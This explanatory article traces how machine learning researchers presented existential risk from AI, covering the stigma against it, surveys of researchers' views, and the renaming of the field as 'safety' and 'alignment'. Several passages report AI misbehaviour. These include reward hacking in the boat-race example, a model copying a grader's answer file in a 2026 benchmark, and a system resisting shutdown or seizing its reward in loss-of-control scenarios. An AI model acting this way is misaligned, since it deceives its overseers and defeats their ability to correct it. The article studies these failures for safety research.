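# Academic respectability and how machine learning researchers present existential risk from AI

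## What does it mean to reframe existential-risk research as ordinary machine learning?

Reframing existential-risk research as ordinary machine learning means describing research motivated by existential risk in terms that do not mention it. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. For years many of their academic colleagues treated the claim as unserious, and many of the people who believed it presented their work as something else, such as research on making models reliable or on the faults of systems already in use. Whether the people who reframed their work also came to think catastrophe less likely is a separate question.

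### Existential and catastrophic risk

Authors define "existential" differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies it to any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The U.S. Code covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and asks, among other things, whether the relevant loss is of potential or of expected value. A civilisation that survives with a slim chance of recovery has lost most of its expected value, but arguably not its potential.

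Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, but it covers any risk of harm on a very large scale, even if the harm is not permanent or total. Sources set that scale differently. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, on a 2022 bill about global catastrophic risk, refers to risks that could significantly harm, set back or destroy civilisation worldwide. In the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a bill on the most advanced AI models, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The world's population is about eight orders of magnitude larger than 50. When an author replaces "existential" with "catastrophic", readers therefore can't tell from the sentence alone whether the claim has changed or only the word. Even sympathetic historians use the two terms interchangeably. Burden (2023), in *From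 Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, sums up the case for "x-risk" with an estimate of a 5% chance of "catastrophic risk" from AI by 2070.

Concern about existential risk came to machine learning largely from outside the field. According to Burden, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the institute later turned to the dangers of such systems. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, described a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the Earth into a factory and blocks anyone who tries to interfere. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience while deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was taking off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard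 textbook, gave colleagues a more everyday example, in which a robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then set out five problems on which engineers could run experiments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes that agenda as making the philosophical concern operational.

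### How the field publishes, and what it studies

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences and rely less on journals than most scientists do. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit finished papers by a fixed deadline, and a few anonymous reviewers, typically researchers who write similar papers, score each one without seeing the authors' names. The authors can reply, and then a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. The conferences reject most submissions, so the opening page, where authors explain why their problem matters, has to persuade reviewers who may not share the authors' larger hopes or fears.

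Authors usually also post a preprint, a public copy that need not have passed any review, and colleagues may read and cite it long before a conference decides whether to accept the paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) note in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety research often appears first as a preprint, and that much discussion takes place outside peer review, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. One person can write up the same result in one register for a conference and in another elsewhere, and a count of words in conference papers will include only the conference version.

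Researchers who reframe existential-risk work borrow vocabulary from several established subjects. Robustness research studies whether a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or chosen to mislead it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers test a model against misleading inputs by specifying a "threat model", which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. As an example of unusual inputs without an attacker, Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that learned its habits in an office and is dangerous on a factory floor. Trustworthy machine learning is an umbrella term for work on robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's output by examining the computations that produced it. Research on present harms studies the damage that deployed systems already do, such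 as discrimination, surveillance or misinformation. These subjects have their own purposes, so a paper in one of them is not necessarily a disguised paper about extinction.

They also make up most of the peer-reviewed research labelled as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes in November 2023 for papers that paired AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 papers out of 2,666 search results and another 117 found by following citations. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted inputs. The smallest of the eight categories was "undesirable behavior". Its representative papers, on agents that accept correction and agents that can rewrite their own code, are about the closest on the list to Bostrom's worries. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is broad and continuous with older engineering,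 and that tying it to existential risk may drive away people who do good work on it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is useful for showing which topics papers cover, but it provides little evidence about motives. They kept only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI, and the stated motivation is the part of a paper that reframing changes.

### One experiment, two introductions

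In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they used the game's points as the reward, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. They assumed that a strategy that earned many points would also finish the race quickly, but training selected strategies only for their points.

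The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which an easy solution formally maximises the objective but perverts what the designer meant.

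OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents its result as a reliability problem. The post calls the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game but adds that imperfect measures can sometimes lead to dangerous actions. It also says the behaviour violates the engineering principle that systems should be "reliable and predictable". It proposes technical remedies: having the program imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it learns the goal of a race.

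Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story of the same boat in a chapter on rogue AIs, as an instance of one way people might lose control of a system. Their argument runs on from the lagoon roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write down everything people value, so designers will go on using measurable stand-ins.
2. More intelligent systems will be better at finding ways to score well on the stand-in without doing the job.
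3. People will give such systems more power to act in the world.
4. In the worst case a very powerful system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, without regard for human life.

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on whatever its errand, and a system with a wrong objective has the same reason to stop its designers from correcting it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues from scenarios like these that developers should apply the precautionary principle where the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown.

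The reliability version keeps the experiment, the measurement and the remedies. It leaves out the claim that the fault could become irreversible, any estimate of how likely that is, and the reason for working on this bug before others. It also assumes that the engineers can stop the boat and rewrite the reward, which is the point in dispute for more capable systems.

The omission is sometimes partial. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss the boat in *Specification gaming* without mentioning extinction, but they make most of the loss-of-control argument in engineering terms. They argue that a better learning algorithm can exploit a small error in the objective that a weaker one would miss, and that a very advanced system could hijack the computer it runs on and set its own reward.

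There is also a decent case for leaving out the later steps of the argument. The boat example shows that a program will exploit a bad measure, but it doesn't show step 3 or step 4, and the program didn't resist being switched off. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative. A researcher may also doubt the later steps. Burden reports two such doubts from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: that if progress is gradual, engineers will probably see moderately capable systems misbehave and correct the next ones, and that understanding what an operator intends is itself part of being capable. Someone who is persuaded by those points and writes only about reliability is not reframing existential-risk research.

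The same mechanism also appears in a third area, research on present harms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the algorithm picked out fewer than half as many of them for extra care as it should have. Here too, a measure stood in for a goal, and a paper about it could be presented as work on fairness, on reliability or on how loss of control might come about.

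### Topic, words, stated probability and belief

Arguments about reframing tend to go wrong by treating one kind of evidence as if it were another. At least four things can vary separately:

- the topic, meaning what a researcher works on;
- the words the researcher uses for it;
- the stated probability, meaning the chance of catastrophe the researcher gives when asked;
- the belief the researcher holds privately.

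A recent conference paper shows how little one of these determines the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), published at ICML, tested 13 language models from four companies on multi-step computing tasks that left room for cheating. In one run, a model found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two steps, while the honest route took about eight. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across the models, and closing the loopholes cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8%. The paper studies the same problem as the lagoon example from ten years earlier, and describes it in engineering terms. Its impact statement expresses the hope of improving "the safety and reliability of deployed systems". The main text does not discuss extinction or loss of human control, though it cites findings that models which learn to cheat may go on to deceive. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe,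 and readers cannot tell what Thaman privately believes about one.

Labels are a poor guide even to a paper's topic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they apply from the one they actually use to sort cases. They suggest that many safety researchers would agree that their field covers any effort to reduce harm from AI, yet in practice often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to it. A count of papers labelled "AI safety" is subject to the same confusion.

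Each layer also needs its own method of measurement. Topics can be identified from methods and experiments. Words can be counted using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Stated probabilities come from surveys and interviews, and they depend on whether the question is about extinction or catastrophe, by what date, and from what cause. No method measures private belief directly. Some people may have no number in mind until they are asked for one, and others may shade their answer. When social pressure leads someone to publicly express a view they do not hold, social scientists call it preference falsification. If enough people do it, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others believe. For example, the researchers in a department could all be worried while each thinks the others are sceptics.

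### Four explanations for a fall in talk of catastrophe

If machine learning papers discuss catastrophe less often over some period, several explanations are possible, and they predict different things. Researchers may have changed only their wording and kept their beliefs. Their beliefs may have drifted through habit, the company of sceptical colleagues, or years of describing their work in milder terms. Different people, with other interests, may have entered the field. Or new evidence may have come in, and researchers reasonably updated on it.

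| Explanation | In papers | In surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words changed | The same authors run the same kinds of experiment and drop the catastrophe terms, which survive on forums and in talks | Confidential answers stay level; answers under people's own names may be lower |
| Beliefs drifted | An author's wording softens, and over some years the choice of problems follows | The same people give lower numbers when asked again, even anonymously, and can name no result that moved them |
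| Different people entered | Long-standing authors write as before; newcomers' papers account for the fall | The group's average or median falls; the answers of earlier members stay level |
| New evidence came in | Authors cite particular results and give up particular premises soon afterwards | Old hands and newcomers move together, mostly on questions the results bear on |

New people entering a field can shift its overall opinion substantially even if nobody changes their mind, which statisticians call a composition effect. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 60 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 40 put it at 1%. The median answer is 10% and the mean is 6.4%. Then 200 people join, drawn by good jobs and interesting problems, and all of them say 1%. If the original members keep their answers, the median drops to 1% and the mean to 2.8%. A survey that draws a fresh sample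 each time would show a sharp drop in concern, while one that returns to the same people would show no change.

New evidence can change what researchers write without making them less worried. Early arguments for existential risk assumed that AI would suddenly become superintelligent. Burden describes how the research group AI Impacts then looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology and found them rare, and how other writers worked out scenarios in which gradual progress still ends badly. A word count would find fewer mentions of sudden superintelligence, even though these writers had revised only that premise and still concluded that AI poses an existential risk.

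Changed wording and drifting beliefs are the hardest explanations to tell apart. If the pressure that keeps researchers from mentioning catastrophe in papers also affects their survey answers, those who have changed only their vocabulary will report lower probabilities of catastrophe, just as they would if their beliefs had drifted. Stronger guarantees of anonymity help. So does observing choices that require some sacrifice, such as turning down a job or staying with a problem that matters only if catastrophe is a real possibility, although people take and leave jobs for many reasons.

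## How strong was the stigma against catastrophe claims, and has it lifted?

A claim carries stigma when people lose standing for raising it, however well they argue, and not merely when colleagues think it false or too remote to spend time on. A researcher who says nothing about extinction may fear that loss of standing, or may simply find the idea far-fetched. People who raised catastrophic risk in machine learning describe open ridicule in the years after 2013, polite indifference from about 2016, and much more willingness to talk from 2022. Most of these people were worried about AI themselves, though, and in interviews, ordinary researchers expressed more unfamiliarity and honest doubt than contempt.

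### Ridicule in Montreal

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. He has also described how attitudes changed year by year.

When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, then still a fringe subject, he already worried that AI could lead to human extinction. He hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons to be calm, but found that hardly anyone had thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth". He remembers the whole table looking at him as if he were crazy. They also seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

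Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid. Krueger says the press coverage annoyed virtually every AI researcher and that they dismissed it as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the worries to people reading too much science fiction. He played them down on Radio Canada and posted the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He says that when he began arguing about this with other researchers, almost all of them mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

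The mailing list complicates the story a little. The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Some of the arguments were poor (Bengio pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent), but a famous supervisor doesn't usually argue with a master's student at such length about a taboo subject. Krueger also wrote in his own email, which he has since published, that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He may have been trying to persuade the group, but he wrote this at the time, and it is much more cheerful than what he remembers now.

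The best-known put-down of the period came from Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He compared concern about AI catastrophe to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, implying that the problem was too distant to work on. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) also quotes him saying that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to "sentience and consciousness". Ng seems to have been sincere in both objections, but the second answers a weaker version of Bostrom's argument, which requires only a capable machine with the wrong objective, not a conscious one.

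Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, attributes the field's reaction to "cultural and historical" causes. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers worked on narrow tasks such as driving and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed they didn't understand the technology. Krueger offers this history as an explanation of a mistake, but it is also a fair defence of the sceptics, because researchers whose field had been embarrassed by its grand predictions had good reason to be suspicious of new ones, including frightening ones.

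### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 the quarrel moved into print. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought journalists were exaggerating the danger and set out to show what the experts believed. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records what he did. In March the field's main American scientific society, AAAI, sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with long and significant records in AI. It had one question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

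| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | 0% |

Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

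Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that the poll had not asked about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, though he was one of the best-known people worried about the risk. They added that nobody ignores the catastrophic risks of climate change just because they are decades away, and that one could use the same figures to claim that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

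They were right that a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive isn't evidence of how likely it is to cause harm, but their counter-evidence was thin. They cited a survey by Bostrom of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Only 29 of the hundred replied, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. Etzioni's poll also supports a more modest conclusion than the one he drew. Most of the fellows who answered thought superintelligence was a long way off, and people who think so can reasonably choose to work on something else without fearing stigma.

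The article also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for this, both to Bostrom and in a published reply to Dafoe and Russell, and said that scientists should assess statements about risk on the basis of data. Disagreement and stigma appear a few paragraphs apart in his article. Dafoe and Russell could use facts to rebut the poll, whereas the comparison with Trump could only make other researchers wary of being associated with Bostrom.

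*New article from Oren Etzioni* later listed the warning signs that would change Etzioni's mind, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and systems that formulate their own learning problems. By committing to these signs in advance, Etzioni was disagreeing in the ordinary scientific way, whether or not he picked the right ones.

Other dismissals compared the claims to films. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell's article in IEEE Spectrum, quotes a major report on the future of AI from AI100, a long-running study at Stanford. The report's denial that superhuman robots are coming begins with the words "Unlike in the movies". Russell found it odd that AI researchers, of all people, would claim such machines were impossible. Phrasing the forecast this way also made anyone who disagreed sound as if they had got their ideas from films.

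### Polite disinterest, and "toxic words"

By then Krueger was noticing that people treated him differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared, and a leading machine learning conference had hosted its first workshop on AI safety. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. Krueger says he felt like a cult member whose acquaintances would rather not hear about the cult. Bengio had softened too, and now thought the concern was valid. He was glad that a few people were working on it, but he saw more pressing problems.

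It is hard to tell from anecdotes like these whether the strangers were avoiding a taboo or were just not very interested, since researchers rarely take a strong interest in each other's topics. A 2016 survey of authors at the main conferences, by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives some evidence for lack of interest. It described a version of Russell's argument about badly specified goals and asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field. About 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable, and roughly 8% said more. Many of the same people accepted that the argument pointed to a real problem but didn't rank it highly.

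After 2020, large language models made alignment a practical subject with commercial value, because companies needed models that did what users asked. Krueger says the default attitude became that alignment is a real problem but not an existential one. From 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had began coming to him with serious worries about extinction. Many dropped hints first to see how the other person would react. This is Krueger's best evidence of stigma, since people who merely doubt a claim don't need to gauge reactions before mentioning it.

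Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two safety researchers, wrote that in 2022 "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in machine learning, and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as "not serious" or "science fiction". They thought safety was becoming more normal because people associated it with robustness and reliability, which the field respected. Hendrycks had already acted on this view in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he and three colleagues wrote for academics. He judged that many of these readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

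The "toxic words" report rests mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field, as Woodside acknowledged when a reader objected that Grace's survey looked friendlier. Woodside added that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. The distinction is sensible, because a researcher can rate a problem as important and still have a low opinion of the group that works on it. Hendrycks and Woodside also gave a reason for this low opinion that is unrelated to taboo, which is that safety researchers had complained a great deal and produced few good papers.

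### What researchers said to an interviewer

Interviews with people who had no stake in the argument are a useful check on all this. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML and interviewed 86 of them over video for 40 to 60 minutes each. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid selecting for people who were already worried. Gates asked when AI might become general enough to do a chief executive's job, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

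Most of the researchers had not thought 50 years ahead, and many told Gates that the question was very difficult. Many were also tired of talk about *The Terminator*. But they gave reasons for their doubts, and the reasons varied:

- engineers would test systems and catch faults before release;
- designers would not write objectives that produced such behaviour;
- people could physically stop a machine, or have other AI systems watch it;
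- nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer;
- misuse by people, or nuclear war, was the bigger danger (Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews).

Gates argued against several of these but sympathized with the point about prediction, since a researcher worrying about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress without knowing about deep learning.

The full set included 97 interviews. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build general AI, while 22% thought it never would. They split fairly evenly over whether each of the two arguments was valid. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

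These researchers do not sound intimidated, and many seem to be properly meeting the arguments for the first time. That fits Krueger's complaint that colleagues were ignorant of the case they dismissed. The interviews are limited evidence about stigma, because speaking privately to a curious outsider is much less risky than speaking in front of one's department. Gates also argued back, so some may have agreed out of politeness. But if fear had been the main thing keeping researchers quiet, more of them would probably have arrived at the interview already worried.

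### Did researchers misjudge one another?

Pluralistic ignorance could let stigma outlast the opinions that caused it. A survey can test for this with questions about both people's own opinions and what they believe their colleagues think.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, did this for natural language processing (NLP), the part of machine learning that deals with text and speech. Between May and June 2022, they showed researchers about 30 statements on controversial issues. Respondents chose agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. The target group was anyone with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the past three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were in that group, about 5% of the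 6,323 eligible researchers. Americans were over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had reached the survey through Twitter.

Among respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". That is a large share for an idea whose vocabulary Hendrycks was calling toxic in the same year. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents who identified as members of under-represented minorities (53%).

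The figure does not measure belief in existential risk. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war need not be permanent, "plausible" could mean almost any probability, and the statement does not require that people lose control of anything. *Survey of NLP Researchers* reports a wide range of comments on the question, including the case of a system that fails on unfamiliar inputs and sets off a weapons launch. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others rejected the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all, since people choose its data, design and use.

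The survey did find that respondents misjudged their colleagues' views. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They expected about half to want more input from neighbouring disciplines, and 82% did. Two-thirds thought most work in their own field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be keeping such views to themselves.

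Researchers guessed their peers' views much more accurately on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. About 58% agreed that AGI's benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and guesses about how others would answer split in much the same way. Michael and colleagues also don't list the catastrophe statement among the issues on which beliefs and guesses diverged. So the survey gives little support to the idea that most researchers were privately worried but each believed they were alone.

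This doesn't rule out a weaker form of pluralistic ignorance. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle of the range, which would push their guesses up towards 50% on a statement with 36% agreement and could hide an underestimate. Researchers might also know roughly how many colleagues are worried but not which ones. Knowing which ones matters more to someone deciding whether to bring up extinction in conversation. Michael and colleagues interpret the answers as somewhere between sincere belief and signalling.

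### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly all the direct testimony about stigma comes from people who felt it. Krueger and Hendrycks have spent years trying to persuade colleagues that AI could kill everyone, and their case looks stronger if those colleagues were prejudiced rather than unconvinced. They may also remember being ridiculed better than they remember the objections. The testimony is also biased in the other direction, because people whom ridicule drove out of the subject early probably never wrote about it.

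Some writers who worry about AI risk have treated disagreement as a problem to be corrected. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubt about AI risk with other types of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes, and proposes interventions to reduce it among AI researchers. It lists "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords. Someone with a considered objection might fairly see this as a stigma against doubting the risk.

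Some people had thoughtful objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to fill in a later survey that asked researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some did so by asking respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. Refusals like his can leave sceptics out of survey results, which would make researchers look more worried than they are.

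Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and one of Hendrycks's co-authors on *Unsolved Problems*, is harder to place in either camp. When OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of its language model GPT-2, Carlini went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, he now says he was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but only because it was so incompetent, and that the people who warned about later models had the better argument. He seems to have been sincerely sceptical until the evidence changed his mind, rather than silenced or hiding a worry.

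The strongest evidence of stigma is that some people attacked the person instead of the argument, as with the Trump comparison, and that some said things in private that they would not say in public, as with the professors who sounded Krueger out. But the interviews and polls suggest that unfamiliarity and the belief that powerful AI was far away were bigger obstacles for most researchers before 2022. Stigma probably contributed to the unfamiliarity, since few people read up on a subject their colleagues laugh at.

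### The opening in 2023

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than a thousand researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Statement on AI Risk, which Krueger says he initiated, followed at the end of May. The one-sentence statement called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught a generation of deep learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio also signed.

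The statement was easy to sign because it was one short sentence that committed nobody to a probability, a date or a policy. The list of signatories also let worried researchers see who shared their concern, information that people hinting at their worries in 2022 had lacked. Afterwards, a graduate student who mentioned extinction could point to some of the most eminent researchers in the field as signatories.

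Hinton's and Bengio's changes of position show that the field did not come to sound more worried only because worried people joined it. Krueger remembers both of them playing down the risk around the time of *Superintelligence*. Bengio's beliefs almost certainly changed. It is possible in principle that both men had been worried all along and felt free to say so only in 2023, but this is difficult to believe of Bengio, who was among the most secure people in the field and argued the sceptical side at length when he could have kept quiet. He also moved by stages, from calling the worry science fiction, to calling it valid but not pressing, to signing.

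The statement did not end the name-calling. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, written from the worried side, noted that critics used words like "hysteria" and "science fiction", but granted that it was reasonable to ask how far to trust people whose livelihoods depend on investment in AI or in protection from it. Between 2014 and 2023, the suspicion about people who warned of extinction had shifted from ignorance of AI to a financial interest in it. Academics with no company behind them can dismiss the newer charge more easily.

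Some of them now speak with no apparent restraint. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the situation was a state of crisis and asked for immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally. In an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he called human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He said both under his own name, as a professor. But Krueger was never shy, so his example is better evidence of what a professor can now say than of what a typical professor does say.

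The best recent evidence on researchers at large is a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In the survey, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though agreeing on a questionnaire commits a researcher to much less than putting the word "extinction" in the first paragraph of a conference paper. The respondents fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least likely to know such terms. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already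 worry read them.

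## How was existential risk restated in the field's own terms, and did that win researchers over?

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers who took existential risk seriously wrote a series of research agendas for machine learning readers, listing open problems and inviting others to work on them. The earliest agenda discussed superintelligence only near its end, while the latest had "x-risk" in its title. The technical problems they listed changed much less. People also kept renaming the subject, partly to make it easier for outsiders to join and partly because each name came to cover too much.

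### "Friendly AI", "AI safety" and "alignment"

Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first called its subject "Friendly AI". The term was meant to cover the whole technical problem of making a powerful system safe and steerable, but it sounded as if the only difficulty was giving a machine kind intentions. According to one MIRI insider, this was largely why the institute worked with Stuart Russell to introduce the more neutral-sounding "AI alignment". The same person remarked much later that there was less need to "sell" AI risk now that it had reached the mainstream, so winning people over had evidently been a consideration.

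AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, but early users of the term never agreed on a definition. Russell used "value alignment" to mean matching a machine's objective to the values of the human race. Yudkowsky applied the term to everything relevant to making very advanced AI turn out well. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called his topic "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" at MIRI's suggestion. He used it to mean building systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano has pointed out that none of these definitions amounts to "AI doesn't kill everyone", and he denies that the word ever had that meaning.

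Krueger remembers it a little differently. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he writes that people invented the term to pick out the hard technical problem within existential safety, which was how to build a system you could safely hand power to. Both accounts could be right, since a word can have a broad definition and still be used mainly by people worried about extinction.

Other researchers took up the word "alignment" after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank for the model to fill in. Alignment techniques turned this kind of model into a product that anyone could use. Krueger says that problems he and others had worried about for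 years went from being seen as nonsense to being seen as central "almost overnight", and that researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Under that meaning, a researcher could work on alignment without having any opinion about extinction.

The meaning of "AI safety" had widened earlier. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger says that people adopted the term around 2015 in what he sees as an effort to legitimise concern about existential risk, by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The broader label spread. Among the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022, nearly twice as many had heard of AI safety as of AI alignment. But accepting the label did not always mean sharing the concern about existential risk. When Krueger joined the British government's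 AI safety institute as a research director, he found that his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

The connotations have since swapped. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. (Some government bodies have meanwhile moved from "safety" to "security".)

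### The 2015 research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, supports research on making AI beneficial. In 2015 its research priorities document became the basis of an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the subject into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part opens with jobs, driverless cars, weapons and privacy, and then turns to computer science, which it organises under four questions:

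- verification: did I build the system right?
- validity: did I build the right system?
- security: can outsiders tamper with it?
- control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

The long-term part uses the same four headings, so it reads as a continuation of ordinary engineering. Under validity, the short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term example is a very capable system that takes direct control of its own reward signal. Under control, the short-term problem is how a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to a person, and the long-term problem is Russell's coffee robot. A system that does not resist being switched off or altered is called "corrigible", and the paper describes research on building one as tractable.

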